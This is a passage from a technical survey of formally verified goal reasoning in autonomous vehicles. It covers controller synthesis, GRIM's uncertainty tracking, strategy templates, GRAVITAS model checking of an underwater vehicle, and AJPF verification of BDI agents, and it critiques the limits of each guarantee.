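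This saving narrows the guarantee, because each automaton's proof covers only its own vehicle and does not show that the vehicles will achieve the team's goal together. In *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wiltsche (2013) synthesized controllers for cooperating robots that move on a graph and search for stationary or moving targets. His guarantee covers the robots' common goal of finding and rescuing the targets. In the SDP, that outcome also depends on how the Mission Manager divides up the work.

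### Where the guarantee stops

The SDP's proof guarantees only that a drone executes its assigned task correctly. It still holds if the Mission Manager sends the drone to the airport while the official is waiting in an office building across town. The proof also doesn't cover the components between the Mission Manager and the drone's controller. If the Team Executive gave two drones the same region by mistake, the proof would still hold because each drone would survey that region correctly.

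The proof also covers only what the sensors report. If the fuel gauge sticks, *low* never becomes true, and the automaton stays in its Survey state until the drone runs out of fuel and crashes. In one of the laboratory's tests with an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software could not determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle went far off course, and the goal-reasoning program received no report of the error. A synthesized automaton that relied on the same position estimate would also have missed it.

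A similar gap exists between choosing a behaviour and completing it. The automaton can activate "fly to base", but a separate flight controller has to get the drone there. The example specification assumes that the flight succeeds within one step, but a strong headwind could make this false even with a perfect fuel gauge.

When an assumption fails, the consequences depend on which one it is. If the fuel pump at the base breaks, the drone waits in the Refuel state indefinitely, safe but no longer surveying. If a leak drains the tank while the drone is in its Ready state, the next reading is low, and the table has no entry for that case. Engineers would want to add a default, such as staying at base, but the original proof would not help them choose it. Aha likewise says that synthesis ensures correct behaviour as long as nothing violates the specification.

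Some specifications are unrealizable, meaning that no controller can guarantee them. The drone's specification becomes unrealizable without the refuelling assumption, because the environment can win the game by giving a low reading at every step after the first flight. The return rule then keeps the drone at base, so it cannot keep visiting the region.

The cause can be less obvious. Suppose a corridor separates the base from the region, the flight out takes two steps, and a low reading at any point sends the drone back. The environment can then produce a low reading every time the refuelled drone enters the corridor. This breaks none of the three assumptions, yet the drone never reaches the region. The designer has to add the assumption that a full tank lasts for the outward flight, and somebody has to make sure that it does.

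Bad assumptions can also make a specification too easy to satisfy. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy the formula by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. Suppose a designer leaves out the return rule and requires the drone to visit both the base and the region infinitely often, assuming that a low reading stays low while the drone is away from base and that the reading is good infinitely often. One controller that satisfies this specification flies the drone back and forth until the first low reading in the region, then keeps it hovering there. The reading can never recover, so the second assumption fails and the formula is true. The synthesis algorithm may return this controller because it looks only for strategies that satisfy the formula as written.

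Mistakes like this are harder to notice in longer formulas. A template helps because experts can examine its assumptions once and reuse them for many missions. They still have to check that the assumptions hold at each new site, since a full tank may be enough to reach one airport but not another.

### GRIM: a limit on how long a search may fall behind

The automaton leaves the choice of goals to the Mission Manager. Aha's group also built a version of the SDP, called Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), that makes some of these choices easier to follow. GRIM evaluates every goal by a single quantity, the remaining uncertainty about the search area. It measures this as the length of the search pattern the vehicles have not yet covered.

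The group tested GRIM in a simulated relief operation. Two vehicles had to survey an airport and two office buildings, find an important person and establish communications. Each of the three places was a separate survey goal, and GRIM took each goal through the goal lifecycle.

When GRIM formulates a goal, it sets a deadline and other limits on how much uncertainty may remain as time passes. In Aha's example, it selects the airport first and expands the goal into four plans, using one or two vehicles at normal or fast speed. Each plan has a curve showing the predicted fall in uncertainty. GRIM commits to one plan and, when it dispatches the vehicles, adds a second curve for the worst performance it will accept before it reconsiders. It then plots the vehicles' actual progress against these curves.

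Suppose the search pattern at the airport is 36 kilometres long and the deadline is nine hours after the start. GRIM sends one vehicle, which is expected to cover six kilometres an hour and finish in six hours. The worst-case curve is based on a speed of 4.5 kilometres an hour, which would take eight hours. The vehicle travels at the expected speed for two hours, and then a headwind halves its speed.

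| Hours since start | Expected distance left (km) | Worst-case bound (km) | Actual distance left (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | 18 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

After four hours, the vehicle's progress reaches the worst-case bound, and GRIM evaluates the goal. The survey is incomplete and the deadline is still five hours away, so the goal is neither finished nor failed. But at three kilometres an hour, the vehicle would need six more hours and finish an hour late, so GRIM tries to resolve the problem.

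It could repair the plan by changing its parameters. If the fast setting achieves four kilometres an hour in this wind, the vehicle will finish after 8.5 hours, and GRIM can draw new curves for the rest of the survey.

If the fast setting isn't enough, GRIM can expand the goal again and choose from a new set of plans. Suppose the second vehicle can arrive in an hour and also covers three kilometres an hour. By then the first vehicle will have 15 kilometres left. Together they need another 2.5 hours, so the survey ends after 7.5 hours.

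If neither remedy is available, the vehicle reaches the deadline with three kilometres left. This violates the goal's constraint, so GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. The vehicle can then pursue another goal, such as surveying an office building.

This enforced limit on how long GRIM may continue with a goal that is going badly is a modest guarantee on goal choice. An operator who watches the plot can see a change coming and knows what will trigger it. Aha argues that such clear decision points make the system more transparent, and that transparency is critical for an operator's trust in an agent that can change its goals. But the plot doesn't show whether the new goal will be better, or which remedy GRIM will try first.

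The measure is crude, because a vehicle with a broken camera could fly the whole pattern and reduce the recorded uncertainty to zero without having searched anything. Aha suggests tracking the area the vehicle's sensors have covered, which would be more accurate. He also suggests accounting for how likely the person is to be in each place, because a kilometre of search pattern in one building may be worth much more than a kilometre in another.

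He also wants GRIM to adjust its expectations during the survey. In the example, the vehicle slowed down after two hours, but GRIM did not react until the fourth because the vehicle's good start had kept it ahead of the worst-case curve. A projection from the current speed would have shown, shortly after the slowdown, that the vehicle would need ten hours in total.

The group tested GRIM's resolve strategies with an ablation study, in which researchers remove or simplify parts of a system to see how much each contributes. Aha reports that the strategies let GRIM reason about its goals during execution, improved its performance, and allowed it to complete more goals when conditions were uncertain or changing, but he gives no figures. The group tested GRIM only in simulation, so it is unclear how well the health sensors and assumptions would hold up on real vehicles.

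### When a new kind of goal appears

An obvious objection to the SDP is that each new kind of goal needs a new LTL template. Suppose a drone finds the official and the team now needs a communications relay, which Aha lists as a goal type for GRIM to support in future. A relay drone has to stay in radio range of both the official and the base, so its template needs a sensor for signal strength. The template probably also needs a different contingency, since going home to refuel would cut the connection. The Mission Manager might have good reason to formulate the relay goal, but no vehicle has a verified controller for it until somebody writes and checks the template.

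The library of templates therefore limits the flexibility of the whole system. This has an advantage for the operator, because the library is also a list of everything the vehicles can do under the guarantee. Other designs have similar limits. Rizzo and colleagues, for example, generate new goals by using a planner to break down higher-level objectives, so their agent's goals depend on the objectives and decomposition methods that its designers provide.

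When a goal is added mid-mission, the synthesis manager must solve a larger game, even if the library has all the necessary templates. Meanwhile, the vehicles wait or continue with an outdated controller.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, offer a way to avoid most of this extra work. Ordinary synthesis returns only one winning strategy. If a drone has to visit either of two regions infinitely often, the algorithm might return a strategy that always flies to the first. When a later goal closes that region, the strategy is useless, although the algorithm could just as well have chosen the second. Their method describes many winning strategies at once, so some are likely to still work when a new objective is added.

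They call this description a strategy template. Despite the name, it is quite different from the SDP's LTL templates, which are formulas with blanks. A strategy template is a set of rules about moves in the game, and any strategy that follows the rules wins. The rules come in three types:

- A safety rule lists moves that the robot must never make.
- A co-live rule lists moves that it may make only finitely many times.
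- A live-group rule lists a group of moves. If the robot keeps returning to a place where it could make one of them, it must make a move from the group infinitely often.

In the paper's example, a robot moves between six positions, *a* to *f*, and an opponent controls some of the moves. The first objective is never to reach *f*. From *e*, the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding *f*, so the template forbids the move from *d* to *e*. The second objective is to visit *c* or *d* infinitely often. If the robot keeps returning to *a*, the template for this objective requires it to move from there to *c* or *d* infinitely often. The third objective is to visit *b* only finitely often, so its template limits the moves that inevitably lead there, which are *a* to *b*, *d* to *b* and *d* to *e*.

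The robot combines the objectives by following all three sets of rules. For instance, it could alternate between *a* and *d*, which breaks none of them. Combining the objectives does not require solving a new game, because each template already contains the result of solving its own game.

The same freedom helps when a move becomes impossible, for example because of a broken actuator. Suppose a robot with only the second objective has been alternating between *a* and *d* and can no longer go from *a* to *d*. The template also allows the move from *a* to *c*, so the robot can make that move instead without a new synthesis.

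### Conflicts between strategy templates

Combining rules fails if they leave the robot without an acceptable move. For the survey drone, the template for "visit the region infinitely often" includes a live-group rule that makes it keep flying out from base. Suppose the operator then orders a recall, which requires the drone to stay at base from some point on. The recall template allows the flight out only finitely many times, so the drone can't follow both rules. In this case the objectives themselves are incompatible, and the operator or the Mission Manager has to choose between them.

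Other conflicts are less conclusive. A strategy template describes many winning strategies but not necessarily all of them, so two templates can conflict even when a strategy outside them would satisfy both objectives. The algorithm then has to compute again, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their method is incomplete, meaning it fails on some problems that have a solution. In this respect it is weaker than De Giacomo and colleagues' method for adding goals during a mission, which always ends with either a strategy or a proof that none exists.

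The reason for accepting this weakness is speed. Anand and colleagues work with parity objectives, a general form that can express any LTL specification, including those in GR(1). They cite a proof that solving a game with just two parity objectives is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. By contrast, computing a strategy template for a single objective has the same worst-case running time as computing an ordinary strategy.

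They tested their program, PeSTel, on 1,400 games adapted from the benchmarks of a competition for synthesis software, and compared it with GenZiel, a leading program for games with several parity objectives. When both received all the objectives at the start, their average performance was similar, though PeSTel was faster in more than 90% of the games. When the objectives arrived one at a time, PeSTel was much faster, and its advantage grew with the number of objectives. PeSTel can miss solutions in principle, but in all 1,400 games it found every position from which the robot could win.

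Conflicts were rare in these games, but they may be more common in real missions. A goal-reasoning robot often adopts a new goal because something has gone wrong with the old one, and a retreat or recall is much more likely than a second survey to conflict with the first survey. The benchmark results are good evidence that the method works quickly when objectives are compatible, but they don't show how often a disaster-relief team's objectives would be.

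Strategy templates also address only part of the original objection. They reduce the computation needed to combine objectives over the same positions and moves, so they would suit a drone given a second survey region that is already on its map. But the relay drone's specification depends on signal strength, which the survey game does not include. Somebody would have to extend the game and write the new objective in logic, and the earlier templates would not automatically apply to the extended game.

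## GRAVITAS: model checking an underwater vehicle's goals and plans

In the Situated Decision Process, an algorithm proves that each vehicle will carry out its task correctly, but nothing checks the component that chooses the tasks. GRAVITAS (Goal Reasoning And Verification for Independent Trusted Autonomous Systems) includes both the choice of tasks and how they are carried out in a single model. A model checker searches this model for a plan, and the same search determines which goals the vehicle will pursue.

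Researchers at Griffith University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group developed GRAVITAS for underwater vehicles that must work without an operator. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Systems*, an early short paper by Bride, Dong and colleagues, describes a vehicle that would stay underwater for up to six months with very little outside contact. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applies the system to the REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped vehicle whose side scanners have a range of about 15 metres. Most planners use heuristics, rules of thumb that lead quickly to a good plan. The group used model checking instead because heuristics can miss cases and produce unwanted plans.

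### Goals and tasks in one structure

GRAVITAS represents a mission as a goal task network, a structure that Bride and colleagues adapted from work that Alford, Aha and others published in 2016. Each task or goal *e* in the network has three parts:

*e* = ⟨*E*, *g*, *τ*⟩

- *E* is the set of smaller tasks and goals that make up *e*. It can be empty.
- *g* is the guard, a condition on the current state. The guard of a task states what must hold before the task can begin, and the guard of a goal states what must hold for the goal to count as achieved.
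- *τ* is the state transition, which describes how the state changes.

The state is a list of variables with whole-number values, such as the battery level or whether the vehicle has visited a given location.

The smallest task in the survey mission is "go to location *i*", which has no sub-tasks. Its guard requires that the vehicle has not yet visited the location. Its state transition changes the vehicle's position and marks the location as visited. Several such moves make up the survey of an area, and several area surveys make up the mission.

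To search for plans, the group translates the network into the input language of the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT), an existing model checker. The translation follows a fixed template. For each task or goal, PAT may run any of the sub-tasks, in any order and with repeats, and then checks the guard and applies the state transition. The designers can instead fix the order, as the group did for launch, survey and recovery. Bride and colleagues sketch a proof that the translated model contains all the valid plans of the original network.

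### How a search for errors produces a plan

*Automated Planning and Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Systems via Model Checking* (Saeed, 2019), a master's thesis on GRAVITAS, explains how a model checker's counterexample can serve as a plan. The designer states the opposite of the goal as a rule, for example that the vehicle never both visits every location and reaches the recovery point. Any counterexample the model checker finds is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and the vehicle can follow it.

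The designer can also use PAT to check directly whether the vehicle can reach a goal state. If it can, PAT returns a witness trace, the list of actions that leads there. For a mission with three locations, the trace might be "go to 2, go to 3, go to 1, go to the recovery point". The search is exhaustive, so if PAT finds no trace, the model contains no plan that reaches the goal. PAT can also find the shortest trace or the one that maximises a chosen quantity.

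A witness trace promises less than a synthesized controller, which has a response to everything the environment is allowed to do. The trace is a single sequence that works if events unfold as they do in the trace. If the model leaves open which way a ship will turn, PAT may return a plan in which the ship turns the convenient way. GRAVITAS therefore has to keep checking its plan, which it does in a cycle of four phases:

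- Monitor: process the sensor data to estimate, for example, the vehicle's position and speed.
- Interpret: update the model of the vehicle and its surroundings.
- Evaluate: check whether the current plan still meets the specifications.
- Control: carry out the plan.

If the plan fails the evaluation, PAT searches the updated model for a new plan. The cycle resembles goal-driven autonomy but has no separate step for explaining a discrepancy. The vehicle can detect that it is using too much energy and change its plan without identifying the cause.

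### One currency for energy and goals

A vehicle often can't achieve all its goals, so PAT needs a way to compare them, and it can maximise only one quantity at a time. Bride and colleagues therefore convert everything into a common currency, written Λ. Achieving a goal raises Λ, and using energy lowers it. A move that uses *E* units of energy costs

⌊*r* × *E*ᵏ⌋

where the designers choose the constants *r* and *k*, and the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is 1, the cost is proportional to the energy. If *k* is 2, a move that uses twice as much energy costs about four times as much.

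Each survey point earns a reward, and PAT will leave the point out unless that reward is larger than the cost of getting there. Returning to the recovery point earns far more than all the survey points together, because otherwise PAT might choose a plan that improves the survey but loses the vehicle.

Suppose there are ten survey points worth 100 each. Reaching a point uses 40 units of energy, the trip home uses 200, and the battery holds 360. A plan's score is the value it earns minus the energy it uses. The vehicle can visit nine points and stay out, which scores 900 − 360 = 540, or visit four points and come home. If the return is worth 300, coming home scores 400 + 300 − 360 = 340, so PAT would select the plan that abandons the vehicle. If the return is worth 5,000, coming home scores 5,040, far more than staying out.

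Even so, the return is only a strong preference. The designers can also list critical positions, and PAT rejects any plan that leaves one out, whatever the rewards. The group's example makes the critical positions compulsory but not the return, so a vehicle with enough battery for only one of the two will visit the critical positions and not come home.

The printed code also has a loophole, because it credits the recovery reward when the vehicle sets off for home, before checking that the battery is sufficient for the trip. In the example above, PAT could choose a plan that visits nine points, collects 5,000 for setting off, and ends without the vehicle reaching home. This plan would total 5,540, more than the 5,040 for a plan that gets the vehicle home. Crediting the reward on arrival would fix this. The vehicle did return in the group's simulation, so the simulation may have run different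 code.

The currency provides a basis for choosing between conflicting goals, which De Giacomo and colleagues left to future work. Because PAT searches exhaustively, it can guarantee that no permitted plan in the model has a higher value of Λ than the one it returns. This guarantee on goal choice depends on numbers that people have to set. If they value a survey point too highly, PAT will consistently choose the wrong goals.

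### A conflict between reporting and hiding

Some goals conflict however much energy the vehicle has. In an example from Bride and colleagues, the vehicle has finished its survey and has to report the results. It can send them by sound from underwater if a friendly ship is in range. Otherwise it has to surface and use a satellite link. No friendly ship is nearby, but a hostile one is, and the vehicle should avoid it.

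The model has a variable *reported*, which becomes 1 when the vehicle sends its results, and a variable *contact*, which becomes 1 if it surfaces while a hostile ship is in range. The goals together require a state in which *reported* is 1 and *contact* is 0. The guard of the acoustic task fails because no friendly ship is in range. The satellite task sets both variables to 1. The vehicle has no other way to report, so PAT finds that the required state is unreachable, which means the two goals are incompatible.

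The group then adds a task to the model: if a hostile ship is in range, move away and then report. PAT now finds a plan that achieves both goals, so the goals were incompatible only given the actions in the original model. When PAT finds no plan, the mission may be impossible, or the designers may have left out a useful manoeuvre, which the vehicle cannot invent for itself. The new plan also assumes that moving away works, which it won't if the ship follows.

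### Finding the goals responsible

A yes-or-no compatibility check doesn't identify which of many goals conflict. Bride and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer search for a minimal incompatible set, meaning a set of conflicting goals that becomes compatible if the vehicle drops any one of them.

The algorithm as printed repeatedly splits a set of goals in half, but it has no instruction for a set with only one goal, so it would examine that goal forever. QuickXPlain (Junker, 2004), the standard algorithm of this kind, stops at this point and returns the goal. It also begins by checking that the full set is incompatible. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, proves that QuickXPlain is correct.

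With these two additions, the group's version also works. It splits the goals into two halves and tests each. If one half is incompatible by itself, the algorithm discards the other and continues. If each half is compatible by itself, the conflict must involve goals from both. The algorithm then narrows down one half while keeping the other fixed, and then narrows down the other.

Suppose the vehicle has four goals: report, survey another area, avoid contact, and return to the recovery point. In the original model, which has no evasive manoeuvre, the only conflict is between reporting and avoiding contact.

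| Goals tested together | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Incompatible | There is a conflict to find |
| Report, survey | Compatible | This half is not the source by itself |
| Avoid contact, return | Compatible | The conflict involves both halves |
| Report, avoid contact, return | Incompatible | Keep "report" and discard "survey" |
| Report, avoid contact | Incompatible | Keep "avoid contact" and discard "return" |

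The search needs five tests, whereas testing every combination of one or more goals would take 15. The saving matters because each test is a separate run of the model checker, and the saving grows with the number of goals.

A minimal set of conflicting goals may not be the smallest one. If two goals conflict with each other and three different goals also conflict, the algorithm may return the group of three. The vehicle would have to resolve that conflict and search again to find the other.

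The method also relies on the fact that adding a goal to an incompatible set cannot make the set compatible, which Rodler calls a monotone property. This is true as long as the model stays the same. It would be false if adding the goal of avoiding contact also added the evasive manoeuvre to the model, since the larger set would then have a solution that the smaller one lacked.

### The three verified properties

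PAT can also check the planning model itself, which lets the designers prove something about every plan the model allows. Bride and colleagues verified three properties of their example:

- No plan makes the vehicle run into an obstacle.
- No plan makes the vehicle run out of battery during the mission.
- No plan makes the vehicle surface within three units of distance of a hostile vessel.

All three are safety properties, and they hold whichever goals PAT selects. If the vehicle drops a survey area and PAT plans a new route with the same model, the new route has these properties too. This is the main advantage of choosing goals and planning in one model.

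The properties cover less than their wording suggests. The formula for obstacles requires only that the vehicle's two position coordinates never match those of an obstacle in the model. In the printed code, the vehicle moves from one location to the next with no positions in between. If the verified model worked the same way, a plan could send the vehicle through a rock between two survey points without violating the formula. The model also leaves out any obstacle that the scanners haven't detected yet.

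The battery property likewise does not guarantee that the vehicle reaches the recovery point, because the vehicle could stop far away without running out of battery.

### A guard that compares energy with distance

The printed code for the battery also contains what looks like a mistake. The guard allows a move if

battery level ≥ distance

but the move then reduces the battery level by

distance × energy per metre

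The guard therefore compares units of energy with metres. This makes no difference if the vehicle uses exactly one unit per metre. But if it uses three units per metre and has 150 left, the guard allows a move of 100 metres because 150 is greater than 100. The move needs 300 units, so the battery level in the model falls to −150, and the real vehicle would stop halfway. If the vehicle uses less than one unit per metre, the guard rules out some moves that the battery could power. The guard should compare the battery level with the distance multiplied by the energy used per metre.

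The same guard appears in both the 2019 and 2020 versions of *GRAVITAS*, by Bride, Dong and colleagues. The battery result may still be true, because the group may have used a rate of at most one unit per metre, or a different guard in the model it verified. If PAT had checked that the battery level never becomes negative, it would have found any plan that broke this rule.

However, the group does not print the formula it used for the battery. If that formula made the same comparison as the guard, PAT could have confirmed that every move satisfied it, even though some moves needed more energy than the vehicle had. A model checker cannot detect the error if a designer writes the same wrong condition in both the model and the specification.

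### How quickly the search grows

The group timed PAT on the NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a low-power chip installed in a customised REMUS-100. PAT chose only the order of the survey areas in the simpler test, and also where to enter and leave each area in the more detailed one. Bride and colleagues give the averages of five runs. The last column shows how far the vehicle would travel during the detailed search at its cruising speed of 5.4 kilometres an hour, or 1.5 metres a second.

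| Survey areas | Order only (seconds) | With entry and exit points (seconds) | Memory for detailed search (MB) | Distance during detailed search (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3.20 | 66.9 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 40.26 | 383.8 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 290.70 | 796.3 | 436 |

When only the order is being chosen, the vehicle moves less than 25 centimetres before it has a plan, even with five areas. In the detailed search, each additional area multiplies the time by between 7 and 23. With five areas, the vehicle would travel 436 metres before it had a plan, about 29 times the range of its scanners.

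The time grows so quickly because the number of possible routes grows quickly. Two areas can be visited in two orders, and five areas in 120. If there are four ways to cross each area, this gives 2 × 4² = 32 routes for two areas and 120 × 4⁵ = 122,880 for five. A model checker can save work when several routes lead to the same state. But the battery level is part of the state, and routes that cover the same areas often use different amounts of energy, in which case PAT has to treat the resulting states as different.

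Delays matter more for some decisions than for others. The vehicle can continue its current survey while PAT works out where to go next, but it can't take five minutes to respond to a nearby ship. The group wanted planning to take less than a minute. It considers the detailed search feasible only for fewer than three areas, which seems cautious because the search took 3.2 seconds for three areas.

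For larger missions, the group hopes to use the fact that goal task networks contain smaller networks. *N-PAT* (Bride, Cai and colleagues, 2020) presents a model checker for nested models, which are models whose behaviour depends on the results of other verification tasks.

### Replaying a plan from an untrusted planner

Aircraft and land vehicles may need plans faster than PAT can find them. For these cases, Bride and colleagues propose using a fast, unverified heuristic planner to generate a plan, which PAT then replays in the verified model. PAT starts from the current state and, for each action in turn, checks the guard and applies the state transition. This is much faster than searching for a plan because PAT follows only one path.

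If every guard holds, the model could have produced the plan, so the plan has all the properties that PAT has proved for the model. If a guard fails, for example because the battery would be too low for the eighth move, the system rejects the plan and adds it to a list of disabled plans. The heuristic planner then has to suggest another. The accepted plan may not be the best one, but it has the same safety guarantee as a plan from PAT. Run-time monitors for aircraft also limit an untrusted planner, but they check the physical motion, whereas this system checks the plan before the vehicle carries it out.

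The group gives no timings for the method. It could be slow if the planner makes the same mistake in many slightly different plans, because the system disables only one plan at a time. Someone also has to verify the full model before the mission, though they could use a larger computer for this. The replay is only as reliable as the model. With the energy guard as printed, the replay would accept the 100-metre move that drains the battery.

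### A simulated survey

The group tested GRAVITAS on a simulated mission with three survey areas. The upper-right area was worth 51,918 units of the common currency, the lower-right area 31,313 and the lower-left area 22,807. The vehicle started with 60,000 units of energy. There was a 20% chance of a strong opposing current, which would double the vehicle's energy use for an uncertain period. The group made such currents more common than they are at sea so that the vehicle would have to reconsider its goals. It did this at the end of each survey.

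The initial plan covered all three areas and allowed 14,400 units of energy for the first. A strong current appeared during that survey, and the vehicle used 23,284 units. GRAVITAS raised its estimate of future energy use by 62%. PAT then found that the vehicle no longer had enough energy for both remaining areas, so the revised plan kept only the lower-right area, which offered the greater reward.

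The current then returned to normal. GRAVITAS had estimated that the lower-right area would take 27,216 units, but the vehicle used only 17,411. The scanners covered the whole area before the last planned pass, so GRAVITAS replanned again and sent the vehicle straight to the recovery point, which it reached safely. According to Bride and colleagues' 2019 version, planning took about a second each time.

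This run shows GRAVITAS dropping a goal and bringing the vehicle home without human approval. It also shows how much the choice of goals depended on a rough estimate. GRAVITAS based the 62% increase on one survey, which in effect amounted to assuming that the current would continue. Without the increase, its estimate for the lower-right area would have been 16,800 units, close to the actual figure. The vehicle may therefore have dropped an area that it had enough energy to survey, but we can't tell because the group does not report how much energy that area and the trip home would have taken.

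The current also made the vehicle use more energy than the model assumed, so the proof of the battery property did not apply while the current lasted. A large remaining reserve kept the vehicle from running out of power. GRAVITAS then changed the rate of energy use in the model. Bride and colleagues describe the new plan as "formally guaranteed" to meet the mission's requirements, but they do not describe PAT verifying the three properties again for the updated model.

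Saeed added a hostile ship that moves around the survey area. When the simulated vehicle detects the ship, it can steer away until the ship has left. If the ship is close enough that it might detect the vehicle, the vehicle can instead turn off its engine and wait. In both cases it then resumes its survey. Saeed illustrates both responses with screenshots but doesn't report how often they succeed.

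### From the plan to the rudder

PAT's plan is only a list of places to go. Another program turns the list into a smooth path that respects the vehicle's maximum turning rate, and a controller sets the heading, speed and depth. Bride and colleagues have not verified this step. They explain that they would have to show, for example, that a certain rudder angle takes the vehicle in the direction the plan assumes, which depends on the hardware.

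The three verified properties are therefore guarantees about plans. The smooth path might cut a corner and pass through an obstacle that the plan avoids. As the vehicle rises to a place where the plan allows it to surface, a current might carry it towards a hostile ship.

The group reports running GRAVITAS on the chip used in the REMUS-100, but the missions it describes took place in simulation. It considers tests in the water expensive and slow, but mandatory for a final evaluation. In the 2019 version, Bride and colleagues planned to run more realistic simulations and attempt real-world demonstrations.

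## Agent programs proved in advance and goals dropped at run time

Bride and colleagues verified a model of their underwater vehicle, so their results depend on the vehicle's software behaving like the model. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners avoid this dependence for the part of a robot that makes high-level decisions. They write that part as a small program that represents the robot's goals as explicit data, and they check the program itself with a model checker. This lets them prove statements about which goals the robot adopts.

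### Beliefs, desires and intentions

These programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of a philosophical theory of how people decide what to do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent's beliefs as its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) stresses that these words are metaphors and do not imply that the program believes or wants anything in the human sense.

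A BDI program consists mainly of plans. In Gwendolen, the language Webster's group uses, a plan has a triggering event, a condition called the guard, and a list of things to do. For the survey vehicle in the Chesapeake Bay trials, one plan might add the goal of retreating when the belief "ping" arrives and the vehicle does not believe it is at the safe point.

In many programs, a goal exists only as a pattern spread over several variables, which makes it hard to write a formula about it. In a BDI program it is an entry in a list. Dennis and colleagues therefore extend linear temporal logic with operators that refer to the agent's data:

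- B *f* holds if *f* follows from the agent's beliefs.
- G *f* holds if *f* is one of the agent's goals.
- I *f* holds if *f* is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it.
- A *f* holds if the agent's latest action was *f*.

With these operators, a guarantee on goal choice becomes a short formula. For example, □(G retreat → B ping) requires that whenever the vehicle has the goal of retreating, it believes there is a ping. The vehicle would also have to drop the goal when it stopped believing this. Dennis and colleagues give a similar formula for a rescue robot:

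B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, at some point it must either believe the person is free or intend to free them.

### Checking the program against every perception

The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs Java programs on a special virtual machine. Whenever a program could continue in more than one way, the tool saves the program's state, follows one branch, and later returns to follow the others. It tests the required property at every step. AJPF does the same for programs in agent languages whose interpreters are written in Java.

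The researchers who checked the Remote Agent first had to turn its code into a simpler model by hand. AJPF runs the agent's own code, so it needs no such model of the agent.

Most of the branches come from the outside world. The designers list every perception the agent can receive, such as "human detected", and AJPF tries all combinations. The designers don't have to model where the survivors are or how the sensors work, and the result holds whatever the agent perceives.

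Such thorough checking is slow, because each additional perception multiplies the number of combinations. Webster and colleagues say ordinary model checkers work in seconds, whereas program checkers can take minutes, hours or days.

Some combinations never occur in reality, such as a fuel tank that is both full and empty. If a violation depends on one of these, the designers can rule it out by adding a hypothesis, which becomes a stated condition of the proof. Dennis and colleagues prefer this to a detailed model of the world, whose assumptions users may not notice.

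Verifying a robot's decisions is feasible only if they are made in a component that a checker can handle. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends that designers give executive decisions to a symbolic component such as a BDI agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows this recommendation, using the Gwendolen agent programming language and the AJPF model checker as its example. AJPF runs before the mission, so it doesn't slow the agent down during operation.

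### An unmanned aircraft

Webster and colleagues wrote a BDI agent, the Executive, which decides when a simulated unmanned aircraft should taxi, take off, change route or avoid another aircraft. A separate planner works out the routes, and a flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces. The Executive polls seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, the fuel sensor and a sensor that detects other aircraft. Polling them in turn keeps the agent from being flooded with messages and reduces the number of states AJPF has to examine.

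The group wrote 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. Others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it. The table gives five examples.

| Requirement | Verified property of the Executive | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | If it believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the "emergency avoid" phase | The planner chooses a right turn and the control system flies it |
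| Do not taxi without permission | If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance | The planner uses only routes that the clearance covers |
| Check the fuel before cruising | When it orders the cruise route, it has a belief about the fuel level | The fuel reading is correct and up to date |
| Re-plan around closed airspace | If it believes it has a closure notice, it eventually believes it has started a diversion | The notice is genuine and the new route is valid |
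| Try to complete the mission | It eventually has the goal of completing the mission and keeps it until it believes the mission is complete | The belief that the mission is complete is correct |

AJPF found that an earlier version of the Executive broke one of the requirements. The group traced the error, corrected the program and ran the check again.

The requirement to complete the mission is a guarantee on goal choice, and it forbids the Executive from giving up even if it concludes that the mission is impossible. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that it might be better to let the Executive give up in that case. The Executive can still interrupt its route to avoid another aircraft, because it keeps the mission goal while doing so. An operator who wants a robot that can abandon a hopeless mission would need a weaker property, such as one that also lets the agent drop the goal when it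 believes the mission is impossible.

The collision-avoidance property is weak in a different way, because "eventually" sets no deadline. An Executive that began its avoidance manoeuvre after the collision would satisfy the formula. To prove something about distance, the group had to add a physical model of the airspace.

They recorded an avoidance manoeuvre in a flight simulator and used it to build a model with headings, speeds and positions. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for this manoeuvre. In the model, the belief "separation unsafe" appears only if the other aircraft comes within 500 feet, so they used AJPF to check that the Executive never has this belief. They repeated the check for 1,001 sensor ranges, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held for all of them.

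The result covers one intruder that approaches head-on at a constant altitude. Even the shortest sensor range was 33 times the required separation, so the test doesn't show how poor a sensor can be before the manoeuvre fails.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Rules like these don't help if every available plan breaks one. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to such cases. Its agent, Ethan, ranks the plans by an ethical policy and picks the best one.

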